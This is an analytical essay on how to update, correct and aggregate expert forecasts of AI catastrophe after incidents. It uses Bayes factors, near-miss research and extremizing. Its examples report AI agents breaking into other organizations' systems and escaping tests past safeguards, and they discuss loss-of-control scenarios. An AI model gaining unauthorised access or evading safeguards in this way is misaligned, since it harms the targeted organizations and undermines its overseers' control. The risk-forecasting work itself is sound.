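The rule is also a good check on a forecaster's numbers. Many people who would go from 2% to 3% after a break-in would refuse to drop to 0.5% after a year without one. If a forecaster would go no lower than 1.5%, and still gives the break-in a 60% chance in a safe world, she must believe it has only about a 70% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. That makes her factor 1.17, so the break-in should raise her forecast only to 2.3%.

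### Expecting to be more worried later

In his May 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith used the rule to criticise a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. People saw an impressive new AI model and became much more worried, even though they had expected AI to improve. He argued that if they could foresee that better models would frighten them, they should already have been more worried.

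His example was GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But it is hard to be afraid of a model that doesn't exist yet, so she may guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, which makes her estimate today 18%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, her estimate jumps to 50%, although she has learned little that she didn't expect.

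Carlsmith decided he had made this mistake with his own 5% estimate. He had given a 65% chance that the necessary AI systems would exist by 2070, so his 5% implied a risk of about 8% if they did. He expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced such systems, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

The rule also means that a forecaster can give at most a 1 in N chance to her forecast ever growing N-fold. A forecaster at 2% can give at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 10%, since otherwise her later forecasts would average more than 2% even if they fell to zero in every other case. A sceptic at 0.1% who says that some finding would take him to 1% must think that finding at most 10% likely.

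A forecaster may still expect her estimate to go up more often than down. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, of AI Impacts. You are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your overall risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. The 20% chance of dropping to zero balances this likely two-point rise. Someone who thinks powerful AI will probably arrive, and will probably turn out to be safe, can likewise expect her worry to rise before it falls.

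The argument assumes that the later forecast will be better. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of someone who is afraid of flying and knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. He says that whether to trust a later forecast is a matter of judgement, and on AI he generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more.

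Forecasters have good reason, though, to trust their expected reactions less when an incident is vivid. A forecaster who expects the next break-in to push her from 2% to 6% may be too calm now, or may expect to overreact then. One way to tell is to ask what she would learn from the break-in. If she can name something, such as how long the agents went unnoticed, she should estimate its Bayes factor. If she can say only that the danger would feel real, the expected rise is not evidence by itself, and she should return to her reasons for the 2%.

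### Recording forecasts before the incident

The best time to decide how far an incident should move a forecast is before it happens. Yudkowsky notes that someone watching a single witch trial would hear how the evidence was taken to show guilt, but not how the opposite evidence would have been used. He says scientists write down their predictions in advance for the same reason. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* applies this approach in response to Carlsmith's essay, giving predictions for the next year or so and the changes of mind that should follow if they fail.

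A surveyor could ask for four numbers: the forecast today, the chance of the incident, the forecast if it happens and the forecast if it doesn't. Any three of them determine the fourth, so the surveyor can check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster says 2% today, a 60% chance of a break-in, and 4% if it happens. The break-in case alone contributes 0.6 × 4%, or 2.4%, which is more than 2%. To be consistent, she has to lower the 4%, lower the 60% or raise the 2%.

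The question should describe a class of incidents, such as "before the end of 2027, AI agents in a developer's test gain unauthorised access to another organization's systems". A more specific description would almost never match what happens, and a vaguer one would leave people arguing about whether an incident matched it.

After an incident, the surveyor compares each person's new forecast with the one they recorded in advance for that case. Suppose a forecaster started at 2%, said she would move to 3% if such an incident happened, and now answers 6%. Her log odds have risen by 1.14, of which her earlier judgement accounts for 0.42. The remaining 0.72 may come from details of the incident that the question didn't mention, from unrelated news or from the incident's vividness. Or, as Carlsmith would suggest, she may not have taken the possibility seriously when she recorded the 3%. The surveyor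 can ask her to list what she has learned, with a factor for each item, to see how much of the 0.72 she can account for. This gives much more information about bias than the 6% alone, though it doesn't measure bias exactly.

### Testing a series of forecasts

Forecasters have seldom recorded such numbers, so it would be useful to detect overreaction from their published forecasts alone. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a test that doesn't require judging what the news meant. The test is based on the principle that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become more certain as a result.

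They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule:

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

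Now take an illustrative forecaster whose monthly estimates of AI catastrophe are 5%, 12%, 7%, 15% and 8%.

| Change | Squared change |
|---|---|
| 5% to 12% | 0.0049 |
| 12% to 7% | 0.0025 |
| 7% to 15% | 0.0064 |
| 15% to 8% | 0.0049 |
| Total movement | 0.0187 |

Her uncertainty rose from 0.0475 to 0.0736, so the reduction is −0.0261. She changed her mind a great deal and ended less certain than she began, which is a sign of overreaction.

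A single series doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, however, because the rule concerns averages, and a rational forecaster will sometimes get news that points one way and then the other. In the 2019 version of *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin calculate how extreme a single series must be to count against someone. If forecasts start at 5% and run until the outcome is known, a rational forecaster's total movement has at most a 5% chance of reaching 0.95. This forecaster's movement is about a fiftieth of that.

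Their rule of thumb for pooled data is a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 160 series like hers. The series should also be largely independent, because 160 panelists reacting to the same summer of news would provide little more evidence about overreaction than a few of them would.

The test has another weakness for rare events. When forecasts are far below 50%, any rise increases uncertainty, so a forecaster who moves from 5% to 8% and stays there also shows movement without a matching reduction in uncertainty. Several months of truly bad news would therefore look like bias. In the example, the rise from 5% to 8% accounts for 0.027 of the 0.045 gap between movement and reduction, and the zigzag accounts for the rest.

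Small changes make the problem worse because a move of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to total movement. If AIRO's four models each made one such move a week, their combined movement would take well over a century to reach 3. The test is more useful on questions that resolve within months, where forecasts eventually go to 0% or 100%.

Augenblick and Rabin compared how far forecasts moved with how much uncertainty fell, using 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors also create excess movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this much. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, especially those who forecast often. A panel could therefore use short-range questions to find out which members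 overreact, and treat sudden changes in those members' forecasts of AI catastrophe with more caution. This assumes that people react to news about AI much as they do to news about elections, which nobody has shown.

### When companies start looking

When forecasters see more reports of incidents, the cause may be more incidents or better detection and disclosure. Suppose ten incidents happen in each of two quarters. If companies detect and disclose 20% of them in the first quarter and 60% in the second, the number of reports triples from two to six, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

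One company's disclosure gives others a reason to search their own records, so reports can cluster even if the incidents were spread evenly. This may have happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Some of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed dated back to April. Sorting incidents by the date they happened helps, but the counts for the most recent months will be too low until companies finish searching.

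Uncertainty about the detection rate can remove most of the evidence that a count of reported incidents provides. Suppose a forecaster sees six reports in a quarter and wants to know whether incidents have tripled from ten a quarter to 30. If she is sure that detection is still 20%, she should expect two reports at the old rate and six at the new one. Assuming incidents occur independently, six reports are about 13 times as likely at the new rate, which is strong evidence that incidents have tripled. If she instead thinks detection is equally likely to have stayed at 20% or risen to 60%, that ratio falls to about 0.9, and the reports provide almost no evidence either way.

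How often companies conceal incidents may also depend on how dangerous the situation is. In the earlier example, a break-in had a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe was coming and a 60% chance if not. Suppose companies are more secretive in the first case and disclose half of their break-ins, but disclose 80% in the second. The chance of a public report is then 45% if a catastrophe is coming and 48% if not. A public report should therefore lower the forecast very slightly, even though the break-in itself would be a bad sign.

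For the same reason, comparing companies by their number of reported incidents can make the honest ones look worse. Alexander makes a similar point about sexual harassment. If about 1,000 people in a community of 10,000 have harassed someone, readers learn almost nothing new about the community from a news story about one of them, and the story's appearance may mean that this community hides less than others do. Any database of press reports has these problems, since it can only include what companies disclose and journalists notice.

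Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many incidents have been missed. Suppose a company's own review finds six incidents and an outside auditor finds five, three of which the company also found. This suggests that the company found three-fifths of all incidents, so the total is probably about ten. If both searches tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents, the true number is higher.

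### Near misses

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from an incident that does little harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that organizations find it harder to learn from them than from obvious failures. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. They found that people often count a near miss as a success, and that managers then make riskier decisions.

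A near miss shows that a hazard arose, which is bad news, and that it did no great harm, which is good news. Suppose a company's safeguards are either sound or fragile. If they are sound, an AI agent has a 20% chance of escaping from a test in a given year, and an escape has a 1% chance of doing serious harm. If they are fragile, the chances are 80% and 10%. An escape is therefore four times as likely with fragile safeguards, and the absence of serious harm after an escape is 0.91 times as likely (0.9 / 0.99). Multiplying the two gives a factor of 3.6 in favor of fragile safeguards. A forecaster who considers only the lack of harm will feel safer, when she should be considerably more worried.

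If everyone already knows how often agents escape, a harmless escape should make forecasters feel safer, because the lack of harm is the only new information. The first few should reassure them only slightly. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander considers the fear that sending Ukraine a new kind of weapon might provoke a nuclear strike. Someone who starts with even odds between a 2% risk per weapon and no risk at all should still think the risky theory 48.5% likely after three weapons and no strike. A longer record should reassure forecasters more. Ten harmless escapes, at a factor of 0.91 each, would multiply the odds that safeguards are fragile by about 0.39.

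How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using examples such as a hurricane and an oil rig in a storm's path. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, according to the abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

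Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face break-in, which did far less damage than a catastrophe would. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know what limited the harm. If a safeguard stopped the agents as its designers intended, that is evidence that safeguards work. If the agents stopped because they had no use for further access, the outcome depended on luck, and the forecaster should ask how the same failure would have ended with more capable agents or a more dangerous target.

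## Correcting and combining the answers

A forecaster who knows how much an incident should have changed her estimate can correct it herself, but most panelists never calculate this. A surveyor can try to prevent overreaction when asking the question, or an analyst can adjust the answers afterwards. Prevention is better where it works, because respondents know why they gave their answers and an analyst has to guess.

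### What an hour of training can do

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast more accurately comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. *Better forecasting* describes two versions of the course, one teaching probabilistic reasoning and the other teaching how to develop scenarios. It calls the training a rare exception because there is little evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

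The course taught several skills at once, and Chang and colleagues leave it to later work to find out which ones helped. A better score also doesn't show which kind of error shrank. *The BIN Model of Forecasting*, by Satopää et al., divides forecasting error into bias, noise and partial information, which means using only some of the relevant evidence. If a forecaster's answers vary between 1% and 4% from week to week for no reason, that is noise, and averaging many people's answers removes most of it. Averaging doesn't remove bias, such as a whole panel jumping from 2% to 6% after news that justifies only 3%. Training that reduced only noise would improve tournament scores without preventing that jump.

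We also learn little about small probabilities from tournament scores, because different small probabilities get almost the same Brier score. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute their team's success not only to training but also to finding talented forecasters, putting people in teams, grouping the best together and combining the answers with new algorithms.

### Correcting while asking

A surveyor can build good habits into the questionnaire, such as having respondents write down a base rate before she mentions any incident. When Rodriguez and Harris interviewed Karger, he tried something similar on Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000.

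However, respondents can also take their answer from the examples. When the Forecasting Research Institute removed the least likely events from the list it had shown the public, several people chose the lowest number that remained. There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe, so respondents should choose their own and explain it. Their forecasts from before the incident are a more useful reference, but they should see these only after writing their new answers, or they may just repeat the old ones.

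The surveyor can also list scenarios that haven't been in the news recently and ask about them before the one that has. In the car experiment, people easily forgot causes that the list left out. But a longer list can raise the total through unpacking, so she should ask for the overall probability first and use the list to see how people divide it.

Research using general-knowledge questions gives some support for arguing the opposite case. In 1980 the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people judged their chances of being right more accurately after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. After a break-in, a panelist who has raised her forecast could explain why the break-in might have happened even in a world that stays safe. One who hasn't could explain why it would be more likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Each would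 then have to consider whichever of the two probabilities in the Bayes factor is easier for her to ignore.

The closest test on AI is the institute's 2022 tournament, where people spent months reading and answering opposing arguments. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the AI experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' estimate therefore went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger warns that news during the tournament may have caused the change, and the tournament had no control group to rule that out.

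Asking again after a delay can reduce noise. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in 2008 that the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess, and that waiting three weeks between them increased the benefit. A delay may also weaken the effect of a vivid story. If a panel's estimate rises from 2% to 6% after such a story, then falls to 4% a month later without any reassuring news, the story's vividness probably accounts for the two points that disappeared. But people can also forget real evidence, and AI incidents were so frequent in the summer of 2026 that a month's delay would probably have included a new one.

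Rewards for accuracy are harder to use. Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-range events. Participants paid for accuracy did better than those who weren't, and so did participants paid for predicting what superforecasters would answer. Only the second method, called reciprocal scoring, can be used in a survey about a catastrophe in 2050. After an incident, though, it would reward a panelist for overreacting whenever she expected the others to overreact.

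The most informative step is to randomise who is reminded of the break-in. Half the panel reads a neutral sentence about it before the question, and the other half answers without the sentence. For people who already know about the break-in, the sentence contains no new evidence, so if the first group gives higher answers, the difference measures the effect of bringing the break-in to mind. The difference won't capture the whole effect of vividness, because the second group has seen the headlines too.

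A panel the size of LEAP would have about 170 experts in each half. If their answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, the surveyor could reliably detect a reminder's effect only if it multiplied the odds by 1.8 or more. If the surveyor compared each expert's answer with that expert's earlier one, and those changes had a standard deviation of 0.8, a factor of about 1.3 would be enough.

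No published experiment appears to have used a control group to test how opposing arguments, a delay or a randomised reminder affect forecasts of AI catastrophe. The evidence from trivia questions and elections makes these methods worth trying, and they take little effort.

### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a panel puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% in June and at 6% in August, after a widely reported break-in. The panelists typed a single probability, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the pull of equal shares. Working through the evidence as in the previous section, she arrives at a Bayes factor of 1.5, which supports a forecast of 3%. She uses this as a reference forecast and moves the panel's answer part of the way towards it:

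corrected log odds = w × panel's log odds + (1 − w) × reference log odds

Here w is the weight of the panel's answer. With a w of 0.5, the calculation is:

| Step | Odds | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel in June | 0.0204 | −3.89 | 2% |
| Reference: June odds × 1.5 | 0.0306 | −3.49 | 3.0% |
| Panel in August | 0.0638 | −2.75 | 6% |
| Halfway between reference and August | 0.0442 | −3.12 | 4.2% |

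Publishing 3% and ignoring the panel's new answer would put too much trust in the analyst's factor. That factor depends on her guess of how likely a break-in was in a safe world, and the lower guess in the previous section led to a forecast of 5.8%, almost the same as the panel's answer. Panelists may also know things about the incident that she left out. Their 2% in June may have been too low, if the danger did not yet feel real to them.

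The result depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight of the panel's answer | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% |
| 0.75 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% |

A weight of 0.5 treats half of the unexplained rise as real information. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5, but it is a reasonable default for someone who can't tell how much of the rise to count. A higher weight makes sense if panelists can list specific things they learned. If a randomised reminder alone raised answers from 4.5% to 6%, the analyst should start from 4.5% instead, and the halfway point would be 3.7%.

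The 4.2% also implies a Bayes factor of about 2.2. This means that if a break-in had a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe, it had about a 42% chance in a safe one. A forecaster who thinks 42% is too low should use a smaller weight.

### Scenarios that dropped out of the news

Correcting the total probability can hide a mistake in the probabilities of individual scenarios. Suppose the panel also split its answers among three scenarios. The reference figures come from the earlier example, in which the break-in was evidence mainly about loss of control.

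| Scenario | Panel in June | Reference | Panel in August | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.20% | 1.92% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Attack on infrastructure | 0.30% | 0.43% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| AI-aided pandemic | 0.50% | 0.62% | 0.2% | 0.35% |

The panel's estimate for a pandemic fell by more than half, although a break-in gives no reason to think pandemics are less likely. Perhaps panelists were thinking so much about rogue agents that they forgot about viruses. Moving the estimate halfway to the reference still leaves it at 0.35%, below its June level.

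The analyst should ask the panelists why their figure fell. If they mention a relevant development, such as a new law on screening orders for genetic material, she should treat the lower figure like any other answer. If they have no explanation, she should use the reference figure of 0.62%. The three scenarios then add up to about 4.3% instead of 4.1%. The total hardly changes, but someone deciding how much to spend on pandemic defences would see a risk nearly twice as large.

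She needs to compare probabilities here, because a risk's share of the total can fall while its probability rises. If the pandemic's share had dropped from 25% of the June total of 2% to 10% of the August total of 6%, its probability would have risen from 0.5% to 0.6%.

### Combining forecasts that differ 400-fold

A panel's overall estimate also depends on how the analyst combines its members' answers. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

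| Rule | Result | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 10.5% | One forecaster is right, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Median | 2% | Extreme answers are mostly mistakes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% | Errors in log odds are as likely to be upward as downward |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.4% | Forecasters have separate evidence and pull their answers towards 50% |

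The analyst finds the geometric mean of the odds by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 then multiplies that average by 1.5, which moves the combined probability further from 50%.

The mean depends mostly on the most worried person. The forecaster at 40% contributes 8 of its 10.5 percentage points, and if she went up to 60%, the mean would rise to 14.5%. The geometric mean would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7%, but it is very sensitive to tiny answers. If the forecaster at 0.1% said one in a million instead, the geometric mean would fall from 2.3% to 0.6%, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of 0%, like Huang's, would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. An analyst who uses it therefore has to set a lowest permitted answer in advance, and that choice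 can affect the result as much as the panelists' answers do. The median avoids both problems, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle.

The geometric mean of the odds has one clear advantage when forecasters update after an incident. If all five forecasters multiply their odds by 1.5, the combined odds also rise by a factor of 1.5. The mean of their probabilities rises from 10.5% to only 13.6%, though multiplying the corresponding odds by 1.5 would give 15%.

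*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) gives some evidence about which rules work for everyday questions. It compared them on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging log odds gave a logarithmic score of 0.410, and averaging probabilities gave 0.439 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped even more, improving the 0.410 to 0.370. The latest forecasts use the most information on a question that closes next month, but on one about 2050 they may mainly reflect recent headlines. Recency weighting would therefore be a poor choice for AI catastrophe just after an incident.

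Karger would rather not combine the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts into one number. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he suggests making the decision with each group's figure and checking whether the decision changes. In the example, a safety measure that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.3% passes under all four rules, so nobody needs to choose between them. If the threshold is 5%, the measure passes only under the mean, and decision-makers should know that. For a single headline figure, the median seems the safest choice, published with the full range of answers.

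### Why extremizing is hazardous here

Extremizing has a good record on ordinary questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The formula did better than several widely used rules for combining forecasts.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving an averaged forecast away from 50% can help. First, someone whose best estimate is 99% can err upward by at most one point but downward by many, so random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. Second, forecasters know they lack some of the evidence, so they give probabilities closer to 50%. If ten people each say 60% for different reasons, a person who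 knew all ten reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

The lopsided errors affect the mean but not the median, and arguably not the average of the log odds, so an analyst who uses either of the latter two has little need to correct for these errors. The remaining reason to correct is the missing evidence, where Baron and colleagues assume that cautious forecasters shift their answers towards 50%. This is plausible for a question such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, which was in their data. But a forecaster who feels ignorant about AI catastrophe is more likely to shift her answer towards a low base rate. Her caution then makes her answer too low, and extremizing away from 50% makes it lower still.

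Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Suppose two experts start from a 1% base rate for a disaster, and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of 5. Each says 4.8%, but someone with both pieces should say 20%. Pushing the experts' average away from 50% would lower it, although it should rise fourfold.

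For the five forecasters, everything depends on the base rate from which they started. This table keeps the factor of 1.5 and changes only the point from which the analyst extremizes:

| Starting point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4% |
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

An analyst can estimate the starting point for extremizing from past Metaculus questions. About 36% of the events in Sevilla's data happened, and extremizing away from 36% gave a better logarithmic score (0.340) than extremizing away from 50% (0.351). Sevilla admits that using the outcomes of the same questions to find the 36% was "in a sense cheating". Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to use, and defensible base rates range from a few in a million to more than one in ten.

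Even a good starting point wouldn't justify extremizing if the experts relied on the same evidence. If the two experts in the example had found the same piece, the right answer would be 4.8%, with no correction. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share information, it can even be right to move the average back towards the base rate. Panelists reacting to one famous break-in share most of their new evidence. AI models also share evidence, since they learn from similar data. Eric Neyman, whose theoretical work Sevilla applied, suspects that forecasts should be extremized less the more closely they agree, because agreement suggests overlapping information. That is a reason not to extremize the forecasts from AIRO's four models, three of which gave similar figures for 2050.

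It is also hard to choose the size of the factor. Baron and colleagues looked for the factor that would have given the best scores on 80 questions from the first year of the tournament. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert, it was 1.78 with the median and 2.43 with the mean. For the others, it was 2.34 with the median and 3.08 with the mean. In later work they found cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. They also expect less need for extremizing when nobody can obtain the missing information, as is the case for much of what matters about 2050. Applying 1.78 to the LEAP experts' median of 2% would cut it to 0.1%, using a factor derived from questions about foreign politics. Until somebody can justify both a factor and a starting point for AI catastrophe, the analyst should not extremize.

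### Weighting forecasters by test questions

An analyst can give more weight to forecasters who do well on questions with known answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this. Experts give ranges for a set of test quantities whose true values only the analyst knows. She scores each expert on calibration, meaning whether the true values fall inside the ranges about as often as the expert's probabilities imply, and on information, meaning how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor.

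Suppose, as a simplification, that experts give 90% ranges for ten quantities. A well-calibrated expert should capture about nine of the true values. Capturing only eight is not unusual, since a well-calibrated expert would capture eight or fewer about 26% of the time. But she would capture four or fewer only about once in 7,000 times, so an expert who captures four gets no weight in the combined estimate, whatever her credentials.

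The method helps when the test questions draw on the same knowledge as the real question. It could work for parts of a scenario, such as how many criminal groups attempt a type of cyberattack or how often agents get past a safeguard. Companies' unpublished test results would make good test questions. The method is much harder to apply to the total probability of catastrophe, because knowing how often agents escape from tests is only loosely related to predicting whether governments would contain an escaped agent. Worried and sceptical forecasters also tend to agree about the near future, so test questions may barely separate them.

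A weak test of forecasters' skill can greatly change the combined probability. If the forecasters who answered 0.5% and 2% shared all the weight equally, the mean would be 1.25%. If those who answered 10% and 40% shared it, the mean would be 25%. With ten or twenty test questions, luck could easily decide which pair gets the weight. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* points out that weights estimated from past performance are often so noisy or biased that a simple unweighted combination does best. Cooke's weights are therefore best suited to the parts of a scenario that have good test questions, and the equally weighted result should appear beside them.

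### Keeping the analyst's opinion out

The main danger in all these corrections is that the analyst's own view ends up in the result. In the worked case she chose both the Bayes factor and the weight. An analyst who thinks the risk is exaggerated could choose a factor of 1.06 and a weight of 0.25, and turn the panel's 6% into 2.8%. A worried analyst could choose 3 and 0.75, and get 5.9%. Each could defend every step, and neither would need to be dishonest, since it is easy to stop looking for errors once a number seems right.

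The analyst can remove most of this freedom by fixing a rule before the incident. She publishes which kinds of incident will trigger a correction, the weight, how she will combine answers, and how she will treat scenarios whose probabilities fall without explanation. For the Bayes factor, she can have the panelists record in advance how far such an incident would move them, and use the median. Her own opinion then affects the result only through choices she made before she knew which way they would push it.

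She should also print the raw and corrected figures side by side, so that a reader who rejects the correction can ignore it. For the worked case, a full entry would be:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Raw panel forecast, June | 2% |
| Raw panel forecast, August | 6% |
| Bayes factor | 1.5 |
| Reference forecast | 3% |
| Weight of the August answer | 0.5 |
| Corrected forecast | 4.2% |
| Range for weights from 0.25 to 0.75 | 3.5% to 5.0% |

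The rule has to work in both directions. It should raise a panel's forecast when the panel barely reacts to strong evidence of danger, and limit the drop in its forecast when the panel becomes too hopeful after good news. An analyst who corrected only overreactions to bad news would lower the published forecast year after year, whatever happened.

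## Judging whether the corrected number can be trusted

Even a careful correction, like the one that moved a panel from 6% to 4.2%, can leave the forecast far from the truth. Nobody can check the forecast against the outcome before 2050, and governments have to make decisions well before then. The best evidence available now is how accurate similar forecasters have been on questions that resolved sooner.

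### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. A summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

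| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' forecasts implied about 1 in 500. But a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. If the results were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence therefore favors the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between about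 4 and 65, depending on how strongly the results are correlated.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology. The two groups' equal scores may therefore partly reflect the mix of questions.

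Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which such rules predict well. The participants' combined median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. These results support publishing a panel's median instead of one member's answer, but AI catastrophe has no trend line to compare the median with.

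The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor worried people can dismiss the other side as poor forecasters. But with only 169 participants, a weak true correlation of 0.1 would go undetected about three times in four.

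### Forecasters keep underestimating AI

Forecasters made similar errors about AI outside that tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that both experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

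LEAP's experts have made the same mistake more recently. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" AI progress. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three in total, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

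The next miss was harder to explain by a small test. METR, a research organization, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

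The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that forecasters are adjusting their forecasts. Panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is "technology of the decade" and 8 is "technology of the century". Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

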